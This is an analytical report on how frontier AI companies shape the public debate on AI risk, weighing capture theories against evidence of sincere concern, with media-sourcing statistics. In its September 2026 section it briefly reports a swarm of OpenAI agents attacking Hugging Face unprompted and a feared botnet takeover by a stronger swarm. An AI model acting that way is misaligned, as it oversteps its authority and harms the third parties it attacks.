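# AI companies' influence on the public debate about AI risk, and ways to support independent voices

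## What is being claimed, and by whom?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are among the most prominent in warning that AI is dangerous. Many of their warnings concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Critics say the companies' prominence lets them decide which dangers people discuss and which rules governments consider. They say this draws attention away from present harms, the damage AI already does through, for example, surveillance, fraud, military use, job loss or pollution. Others reply that the warnings are older than the companies, that many outside scientists share them, and that people who have worked inside the companies know things outsiders can't.

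### September 2026

The argument became much louder on 12 September 2026, when the head of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower progress. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, making progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

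The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Training would continue throughout. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean taking enough time with each model to make it safe and have outsiders confirm that it is.

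Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose SpaceX runs the AI company SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed work. The agreement was fairly loose, and Berkowitz wondered whether the four meant the same thing by "slow" or by oversight. Global markets dipped on Monday. By Tuesday, hope of quick action had gone because so few people trusted the companies, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), published by the news site Axios. Some of the distrust came from safety organisations' closeness to the companies they study, some from businesses that wanted cheaper models from other suppliers, and some from officials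 who suspected a bid for favourable rules. Some also concerned money, because Anthropic was preparing a share sale that many expected to be the largest ever.

Two weeks later, the Associated Press raised this suspicion by asking, "What do they have to gain?" Its story, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), pointed to the coming midterm elections and the money the companies and their investors stood to make from stock market listings.

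The point about listings fits Anthropic much better than it fits the other three endorsers, because only Anthropic was about to list. Anthropic (2026) filed publicly for its share sale on 26 October, and its shares began trading in November after the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On the day of Amodei's essay, Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026 and had given safety work as a reason. SpaceX had already sold its shares in June, and Google's parent company has been public for two decades. All four still have investors to please, though, and OpenAI may only have postponed its sale.

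### Four claims that often run together

"Capture" has two meanings in this debate. Regulatory capture is when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. Narrative capture is when those with a commercial stake largely decide how people describe a risk and which remedies they consider. *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories*, an Oxford Political Review essay on corporate "narrative power", argues that narrative capture leads to regulatory capture because governments treat chief executives as impartial experts, who then help to design their own oversight. That is plausible, but either can happen without the other. A company can dominate news coverage and still lose a vote on regulation, or it can shape a technical rule that no newspaper covers.

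Someone who says that companies have captured the discussion of AI safety may be making any of four claims: that companies invented the warnings, that they use the warnings for gain, that they crowd out other speakers, or that they control the research and testing behind the warnings. People shift between these claims, but evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Whether the companies invented the warnings depends on which came first. In a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalled working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before Anthropic existed. This helps Anthropic more than the industry, since OpenAI and DeepMind were already in business. Warnings published before any AI companies existed, by people with none to promote, would be better evidence. It is already fairly clear that the chief executives came late to the narrower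 idea of slowing down. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in 2023. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the arguments about pacing in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August 2026, weeks before Amodei's essay.

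The claim about gain combines two claims, that the companies benefit from the warnings and from the rules they propose, and that they speak *because* they benefit. An economist could study the first by asking who would bear the costs. Evidence for the second could come from internal documents, or from a pattern in which the companies warn more when it benefits them and stop when it doesn't. Evidence against the second would be a statement that harms the speaker's own interests, which is a reason to think it sincere. Altman's postponed listing might count as an act of the same sort. So might OpenAI's recent pause in training its most advanced models, which the company cited to the Associated Press. A call for *everyone* to slow down is weaker evidence, because a joint slowdown could preserve the leaders' lead, an incentive that Olson found critics raising repeatedly.

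Sincerity doesn't settle much, because people can sincerely support proposals that also benefit their company. The investor Gavin Baker told followers that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. We also can't judge whether a warning is true from the motive behind it, because a company could profit from describing a real danger.

Oxford Political Review describes who attended two meetings on AI policy. At a closed meeting on AI rules that Senator Chuck Schumer held in September 2023, thirteen of the 22 reported attendees were technology chief executives. A White House roundtable on AI infrastructure a year later included AI companies but nobody from universities or civil society. Critics picked out these two meetings, so they illustrate the complaint that companies crowd out other voices but don't measure it. A proper test would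 cover many meetings and news stories, and would check whether other speakers get less attention when the companies speak up.

Another version of this claim is about which topics get attention. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was once again pushing aside present dangers, such as military systems that already kill people. If that is right, coverage of present harms should fall as coverage of existential risk rises. Alternatively, alarm about one kind of danger could make people more willing to hear about another.

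The companies were not the only ones proposing remedies in September. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and Berkowitz describes legislators begging the Speaker of the House to stay in session and do something about AI. Berkowitz thinks the chief executives were trying to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. If so, they were trying to steer a debate they did not already control.

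The last claim, about research and testing, depends on who pays for a study, who decides whether the researcher may examine the model, and who can stop publication. It also depends on the results. The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored research to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. Detecting it requires comparing sponsored and unsponsored studies of the same question. Oxford Political Review cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 51 major machine learning models released by industry in 2023 and 15 by academia. This count shows who owns the models that researchers want to study, but not whether ownership affects the findings.

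### The parties

One group of critics objects to corporate power. The AI Now Institute republished remarks by its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, about US defence contracts under which frontier companies were to forecast the risks of AI for the military. Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and that it subverts democracy when the risks are matters of life and death. She wants independent assessment instead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei means what he says, but objects that all of the proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that the government requires bank supervisors and can impose heavy fines, and that monitors without this backing end up serving the industry.

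A second group opposes regulation. Its best-known member is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI who now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy", which the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes him explaining as a "permissioning regime" in which companies need Washington's approval to release models or sell AI chips. According to the site, he acknowledged that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological and have little to do with shutting out competitors. Sacks also objects to the warnings themselves. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he says there is "very little evidence" of imminent catastrophe, but he is open to evidence and concedes that some models pose serious cybersecurity problems. Trump has called talk of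 risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

The dispute over permission is also a commercial dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that a Chinese open-weight model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of one type of coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. A licensing rule could take such competitors off the American market. The people who make this argument have interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in tech companies.

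Karpf and Sacks both complain that industry is capturing its regulators, but they want opposite things. If Congress set up an agency that had to approve every frontier model before release, with enough staff and the power to levy real fines, it would address most of Karpf's complaint and be exactly what Sacks is complaining about. Sacks dared the companies to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose the whole thing as a bid for capture. Karpf thinks voluntary monitoring, with the companies inviting evaluators in on their own terms, would work about as well as Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. So "the companies are seeking regulatory capture" is not much of a guide to policy unless the speaker says whether the problem is rules that only large companies can afford or oversight that has no force.

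Karpf overstates when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei asks governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators too. Karpf's stronger point is that the government would require what Anthropic already does.

Safety advocates outside the companies tend to think the danger is at least as great as the companies admit, whereas most accusations of capture assume that the companies exaggerate it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of an earlier Amodei essay, thezvi objected that Amodei used "doomerism" as a slur against people more worried than himself and played down the central dangers. If this criticism is right, narrative capture might make the public less alarmed than it should be, with a chief executive deciding how much worry is respectable.

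Some dissenters are insiders, meaning current or former employees of frontier companies. Jacob Coxon, who was in the news in September, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and left the industry accusing them of "gambling with our lives" (quoted in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Khlaaf and Shoker are also insiders by this definition. Insiders don't all reach the same conclusion. Coxon thinks the companies are too relaxed about superhuman systems, while Shoker thinks the talk about existential risk distracts from weapons and surveillance.

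The companies mostly answer that they have been consistent. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and Amodei says it has done so even when this brought accusations of hype, doomerism or regulatory capture. OpenAI's spokesperson said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Some analysts see this as a sales pitch. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026) that the companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason.

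### What makes a voice independent

Nearly everyone in this argument asks for independent voices, but there is some disagreement about what "independent" means. In this report, it means free from a company's influence in three respects: money, access to information, and career or personal ties. These are worth checking separately because people are often independent in one respect but not another. A professor who takes no company money may have to judge a model from whatever its maker chooses to publish. A former employee may know a great deal but still own shares or have most of their friends at the firm.

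Third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims, are a complicated case. Olson lists the usual worries about safety organisations. Many employ former OpenAI or Anthropic staff, which is a career tie. They accept free use of the models for analysis, which is both a gift and a form of access that the company could presumably withdraw. They also take grants from organisations focused on existential risk. Such a grant isn't company money unless the donor has also invested in the company, so the donor's investments need checking too. Critics already raise several of these points against METR, the evaluator that Amodei named.

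Fixing one kind of dependence can make another worse. Karpf imagines an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. The desk gives the evaluator excellent access. If the evaluator earns about that much, Karpf expects the money to come from funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic. If the evaluator earns a fifth of that for similar work, Karpf expects them to apply for a job at Anthropic before long. A critic at a university with secure public funding avoids both problems, but cannot inspect the company's training records unless the company agrees or a law compels it.

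## Are the companies' warnings a commercial strategy?

The claim that AI companies invented the warnings is the easiest accusation to check, because it depends on dates. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might keep doing so until it far surpassed people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) lists this idea among the steps in today's argument that AI could escape human control. DeepMind, the oldest of the best-known frontier companies, was founded in 2010.

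### Who was worried before the companies existed

Organised concern about AI risk also predates the companies, though by less. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace recalls trying to contact Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, when he was already writing about the danger, to ask for a clearer explanation of why it deserved so much attention. In 2009 she stayed for a few months with people who shared his concern. She remembers about twenty of them in the South Bay, near San Francisco, and many more who commented on the relevant blogs. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

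Grace is recalling her own friends and has made a career in the field, so she isn't a neutral historian. But anyone can check most of her dates, and the twenty people in 2009 had no obvious product to advertise. Academics were arguing about the subject soon afterwards. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They wanted to know how opinion was distributed, because some people expected superintelligent machines to bring serious risks within decades while others ignored the idea or called it science fiction.

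The blogger Scott Alexander, who comes from the same circles as Grace, made a broader case in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, October 2026). He argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those with ties, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also argues that the warnings would be an "incredibly dumb" corporate plot.

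Alexander's best example of the second argument is Amodei. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei, according to Alexander, had no job in tech. By 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. The same year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI labs to coordinate with an international body akin to NATO. So Amodei supported the idea of cooperation at least nine years before he called for it in September 2026, and before the founding of Anthropic, the company that critics expect to profit from it.

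In the New Yorker interview that Alexander quotes, Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reacted differently and kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Evidence that one leader is sincere doesn't show that another is, even at the same company.

### What researchers outside the companies think

Alexander relies on a survey by AI Impacts, a research project that Grace co-founded, for the views of unaffiliated experts. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round, which went to people who had published at leading AI venues. Most respondents were academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

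Grace's team had used the same wording in 2023. The 1,321 researchers who received that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that used the same question with an audience at Harvard. The mean is much higher because some people gave very large numbers. Grace and her colleagues reported in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording.

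Alarmed researchers may have been more likely to reply. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people and 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. The most useful check for corporate influence is the comparison by employer, in which academics and industry researchers both had medians of at least 5%.

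Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the question's framing and to the survey's links with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly ranks AI alongside nuclear weapons as a threat. Grace replies in the AI Impacts document that this work has been easy to fund, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. This is only partly reassuring, because easy funding from people who share one worldview could itself affect which surveys get done.

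The checks on response bias don't address two other problems. If people who have barely considered a question give the same number as everyone else, the number probably means something like "I can't rule it out". And by 2023 people in the field had heard the companies' warnings, so later surveys can't exclude the possibility that the companies spread the concern. The first round helps with the second problem, because Grace ran it in 2016, when OpenAI was about a year old and Anthropic didn't exist. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction was already 5%.

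So the surveys are poor forecasts, but they are decent evidence that worry extends well beyond the companies' own employees. More recent polling suggests that support for remedies does too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

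Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects public estimates of the chance of catastrophe, with the caveat that people define the word differently: 20% from Bengio, 10–20% from Hinton, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and less than 0.01% from LeCun. Amodei's estimate is close to those of Bengio and Hinton, who have no AI product to sell, which is some evidence that he isn't exaggerating for commercial reasons.

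Alexander goes a little too far in saying that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and, as Swoboda and colleagues note, left mainly so that he could criticise it freely. Bengio is a better example of an unaffiliated researcher who warns about AI risk. LeCun, who disagrees with these warnings, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so anyone who distrusts Amodei's warnings because of his stake in the industry should be equally sceptical of LeCun's reassurances.

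This shows that companies didn't invent the idea of AI risk, but they may still benefit from talking about it. One reader commented on Grace's post that the idea obviously wasn't invented to hype products, but that they couldn't immediately deny that companies were *using* it that way. Another pointed out that leaders who truly found the subject damaging would mostly avoid or dismiss it, but the heads of all three big labs talk about it. The same reader also suggested an innocent explanation, that people who think AI will be enormously important are more likely both to start AI companies and to fear AI.

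A few critics think the companies' warnings are sincere but object to the beliefs behind them. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale and criticizes the labs' "ideological commitments" to it. He thinks outsiders should intervene because the labs hold such strange beliefs. If he is right, the companies' leaders mean what they say but are wrong, so it is a mistake to look for a hidden commercial motive.

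### Advertising the product

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that alarm works as "sophisticated marketing hype". A company that says its technology could destroy civilisation is also telling the market how powerful that technology is. If this is why companies issue warnings, we would expect the warnings to attract money, and companies to tone them down when they start to put buyers off.

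It is easy to believe that the warnings help AI companies raise money. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* distinguishes between two audiences: investors and large business customers, who may hear that only a few companies can build such powerful AI safely, and ordinary consumers, who hear that AI will ruin their lives. The former technology executive Steve Dowling called the warnings "part fundraising", and also attributed them to self-justification, a wish for attention and probably some ego. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and its record share sale came in November, two months after Amodei's most alarming essay.

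But we can learn little from this about what the warnings contributed. Investors could also see growing sales and better models, and companies whose leaders play down the danger, such as LeCun's, raise money too.

Public opinion is evidence against the theory that the warnings are a commercial strategy. Only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll that Axios cites, which made it less popular than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a "ban AI" movement by the 2028 election. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the labs that September as in "full panic", partly over public dislike of AI and hatred of data centres. Amodei published his call for slower progress two days later. A firm that cared only about sales would surely have chosen another subject. Sacks has complained that the chief executives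 are "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", which suggests that the warnings are not successful advertising.

Luccioni and LaCroix answer that public protest also helps the companies, because people who attack "AI" as a single, autonomous force confirm the picture of it that the companies are selling. This might be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since enthusiasm, fear and vandalised data centres would all count as successes. A more modest version seems better, in which the promise of superintelligence attracts investors and the warnings accompany that promise. As a commenter on Grace's post observed, a chief executive who promises investors superintelligence can hardly avoid talking about risk altogether.

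### Drawing attention away from present harms

Shoker's complaint that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers is several years old. In a 2023 editorial, the editors of the journal Nature called such talk "fearmongering" and asked people to discuss "actual risks". *Big bang, low bar* responds to that editorial. Also in 2023, an opinion writer in The Wire argued that the companies have a motive for such talk, because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat demands far less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm they already do.

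Swoboda and colleagues turned this complaint into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy discussions dominated by technology executives who favour self-regulation, corporate messages about future dangers, and legislators who concentrate on future AI. Its second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

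They found most of this argument unsupported. Investment did rise, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern about AI. AI executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in policy on their own industries while minimising the risks, which suggests that the prominence comes from wealth and power. They also found little sign that the companies steer conversation towards the future. In 2024 Google publicly apologised for an image generator's biased output and took it offline, and OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that restrictive agreements stopped staff from telling regulators about safety risks. Such agreements would have been of little use to a company that wanted people to talk about danger. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes, a present harm, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks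 from the largest models.

They concede that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might do nothing about existential risk. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Most of the cases date from 2023 and 2024. Their point about executives is also weaker than it seems. Even if wealth explains how executives gained access, their warnings might help them keep it.

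The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists in Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

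Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years (in the second and third experiments) and how much they would matter. Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not make them rate AI as less capable of causing immediate harm. That rating also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by less in the third, where the rise was not statistically significant after correcting for testing many hypotheses. Throughout, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

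One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, the headlines about existential risk lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, though the corrected result just missed the usual threshold for significance. The third, larger experiment didn't reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction in their experiments, which seems fair.

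Still, they measured how concerned individuals felt after reading a few headlines. Shoker's complaint is about the attention of institutions such as parliaments and newspapers. People can become more concerned about two issues at once, but a parliament has a limited number of sitting days and a newspaper a limited number of pages.

Another version of the theory doesn't require anyone to become less concerned. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, a debate mainly about extinction could put less pressure on the companies than one about employment. The lead author works for a foundation that tries to mobilise the public on AI, so this is partly campaigners' advice to other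 campaigners, though they did test their messages.

None of this shows that companies *intend* to distract anyone, and their behaviour suggests that not all of them do. When Nick Clegg ran Meta's global affairs, he told people to concentrate on "current problems" and leave aside "speculative future risks". Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* suggests that he was encouraging advocates of regulation to fight one another. So a company that dislikes regulation can point to present harms to avoid talking about future ones. Anthropic's worst quarrel with the US government was over exactly the dangers that Shoker says are neglected. Gizmodo reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company after Amodei refused to drop terms barring the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

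### Rules that burden rivals

Sacks's theory is that a leading company could favour strict rules, and frighten the public to get them, because smaller competitors would have more trouble paying for compliance. A licence, an audit or a mandatory test costs roughly the same whether the company is large or small, so a large company can absorb it more easily. Developers of open-weight models may have the most trouble because they give their product away.

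If the warnings are a commercial strategy, we'd expect the leading companies to push for regulation and the companies behind them to resist it. This partly happened in 2026. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter in favour of open-weight models, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. On 28 July, employees of frontier companies released *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). The split roughly matched the companies' commercial interests, although the second letter came from employees rather than their firms.

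The theory that frontier companies want rules that burden rivals does not easily explain OpenAI's behaviour, since OpenAI had as much to gain from a costly licence as Anthropic did. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, were accusing safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. The super PACs' backers included Meta, technology figures allied with President Trump, and OpenAI. OpenAI may have expected to win without rules, or expected Anthropic to write them, but then the theory would apply to only one company.

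The wider industry has also not acted as if it would benefit from regulation. In 2024 Transformer described a lobbying campaign worth tens of millions of dollars to block strict safety rules in the United States and turn lawmakers' attention to China. It counted thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta alone. When Newsom vetoed the California bill on catastrophic risk, he cited the burden on the state's AI companies, which would be surprising if such bills were known to be good for them.

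### Setting the terms of one's own oversight

A company can want to write the rules for AI even if it would rather not be regulated. Scott argues that government-backed management of frontier AI could make a small circle of companies "indispensable to defining the dangers" and to drafting the rules against them. Someone has to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them. The companies have the models and most of the people who understand them, and their past warnings make them look like responsible advisers.

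On this theory, companies should resist rules for as long as they can, then support the mildest rules available once some regulation looks certain. People near the companies describe a similar strategy. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports from anonymous sources that, with some regulation seen as inevitable, companies have concentrated on "molding the rules as favorably as possible". The history of European law is consistent with this. Transformer cites an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations. Meta sent policymakers 134 pages of suggestions for rewriting the EU's AI Act. Google reportedly proposed copying a phrase from its own ethics guidelines into EU recommendations.

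Meta did all this while its spokesman was dismissing speculative risks. A company can therefore get a large say in its own oversight without frightening anybody, so the theory explains the lobbying better than it explains the warnings. The warnings may improve a company's standing with officials who are already worried, but this effect is smaller than the one critics usually have in mind.

The best reply is that regulators lack knowledge that the companies have, so a technical rule written without the companies' help might be useless. That help amounts to capture if the resulting rule requires nothing that a company would otherwise have refused to do. Karpf objects on this ground, arguing that the government would require what Anthropic already does.

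### What the companies backed and fought

Lobbying and donations cost money, so they should be a better guide to what a company wants than its speeches. OpenAI's warnings look unconvincing by this test for most of its history. It called for regulation in public but, according to Transformer, lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers openly criticised.

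In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI changed direction. Brockman scrapped a plan to give the group another $25 million. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California that would require independent audits. Curi found policymakers in Washington frustrated by companies that sometimes opposed proposals and sometimes supported them.

The change has several possible explanations, and there is no good way to separate them because the relevant events happened at about the same time. OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company's positions depend on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly the technology is advancing. The summer's security incidents did give the company new information about its technology. Political hostility to AI was also growing, which fits the theory that companies try to shape rules once they can't prevent them. Researchers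 and other employees say they pushed the company into working with lawmakers.

The last explanation suggests a commercial motive that the usual theories leave out. The best researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them. A company could therefore warn about AI for the purely commercial reason of keeping staff who believe the warnings, and those staff could still be right. Their influence has limits, however. In the same week, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi read as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate.

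Anthropic's conduct matches its warnings better. It lost a powerful customer by refusing the Pentagon's terms, though it later sought a deal, and its researchers also complicated those talks. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is harder to judge. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. Governments could block training they judged too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

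The power to block training goes well beyond anything Anthropic already does, and a government could use it against Anthropic, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to get comfortable oversight. The effect on rivals is less clear. A compulsory wait would hurt the leader most if competitors could use the time to catch up, but the leader would keep its lead if every company had to wait at the same stage. A threshold that covered only the very strongest models would leave small companies alone, but a lower one would cover the open-weight models that Sacks wants to protect.

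Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposals would bind competitors as well as Anthropic, so they don't run purely against his company's interests. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, without requiring competitors to do the same. That is better evidence of sincerity, although six weeks is a fairly small sacrifice and the company had already completed its share sale.

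The table below compares the four theories, and the alternative of sincere concern, with the main observations. "For" means the observation is more likely if the explanation is true, "against" means it is less likely, and a dash means it is about as likely either way. More than one explanation can be true.

| Observation | Advertising | Distraction | Burdening rivals | Setting the terms | Sincere concern |
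|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei discussed the same dangers in 2013 and 2017 | Weakly against | Weakly against | Weakly against | – | For |
| Chief executives fear a public backlash against AI | Against | – | – | For | – |
| Headlines about existential risk don't reliably lower concern about present harms | – | Against | – | – | – |
| OpenAI and its president backed political groups that fought regulation | – | – | Against | For | Against |
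| OpenAI supported state bills once regulation looked likely | – | – | – | For | Weakly for |
| Anthropic refused Pentagon terms on surveillance and weapons | – | Against | – | – | For |
| Amodei proposed letting governments block training | – | – | Unclear | Against | For |

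## How much of the news about AI comes from the companies?

Even sincere warnings could crowd out other speakers if reporters turn to the same few companies whenever they need a quotation. Since at least 2018, researchers have been counting who speaks in news about AI. The share from industry is usually large, but it ranges from about 13% to 67%, partly because the researchers counted different things.

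### Who speaks

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 33% relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Six times as many articles relied on industry sources as on government ones.

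It isn't entirely clear whether the 33% is a share of individual sources or of articles. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes it as a share of sources. This is probably right, because the Reuters Institute's follow-up factsheet, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, puts academics at about 17% of sources, and industry reportedly had almost twice as many as academia. Either way, industry was the largest group but well short of a majority.

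The highest figure comes from a single newspaper. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) studied a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 for The Maybe, a public interest firm. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology. Only 6% came from civil society, according to the firm's own report, Barakat's *Selective Perspectives*. This study and the earlier one covered different countries and outlets, so they don't show that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024. "Commercial technology" also covers much more than frontier AI companies. For example, one article in the sample was about a lawsuit that X, formerly Twitter, had brought against a group studying hate speech.

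*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report from the commercial media-monitoring firm CARMA, covers 6,006 articles published by 500 outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. Among the main groups of commentators, chief executives made up 30%, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22%, academics 14%, NGOs and think tanks 3%, and unions 1%. The executives came from all kinds of companies, including banks explaining why they were cutting jobs. The report's opening summary gives chief executives' share as almost half, which doesn't match the 30% in its chart.

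CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that its count for 2025 covered 12,000 articles and gave chief executives a 43% share. Marketing-Interactive gives the 2025 shares of academics and regulators as 26% and 20%, which leaves 11% for everyone else. If the categories are comparable, executives of all ranks had at most 54% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, so their share did not fall, but academics' share did.

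A group's share of commentators can also be much larger than the share of articles it appears in. Chief executives, for example, featured in "more than one in ten" of the 2025 articles, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

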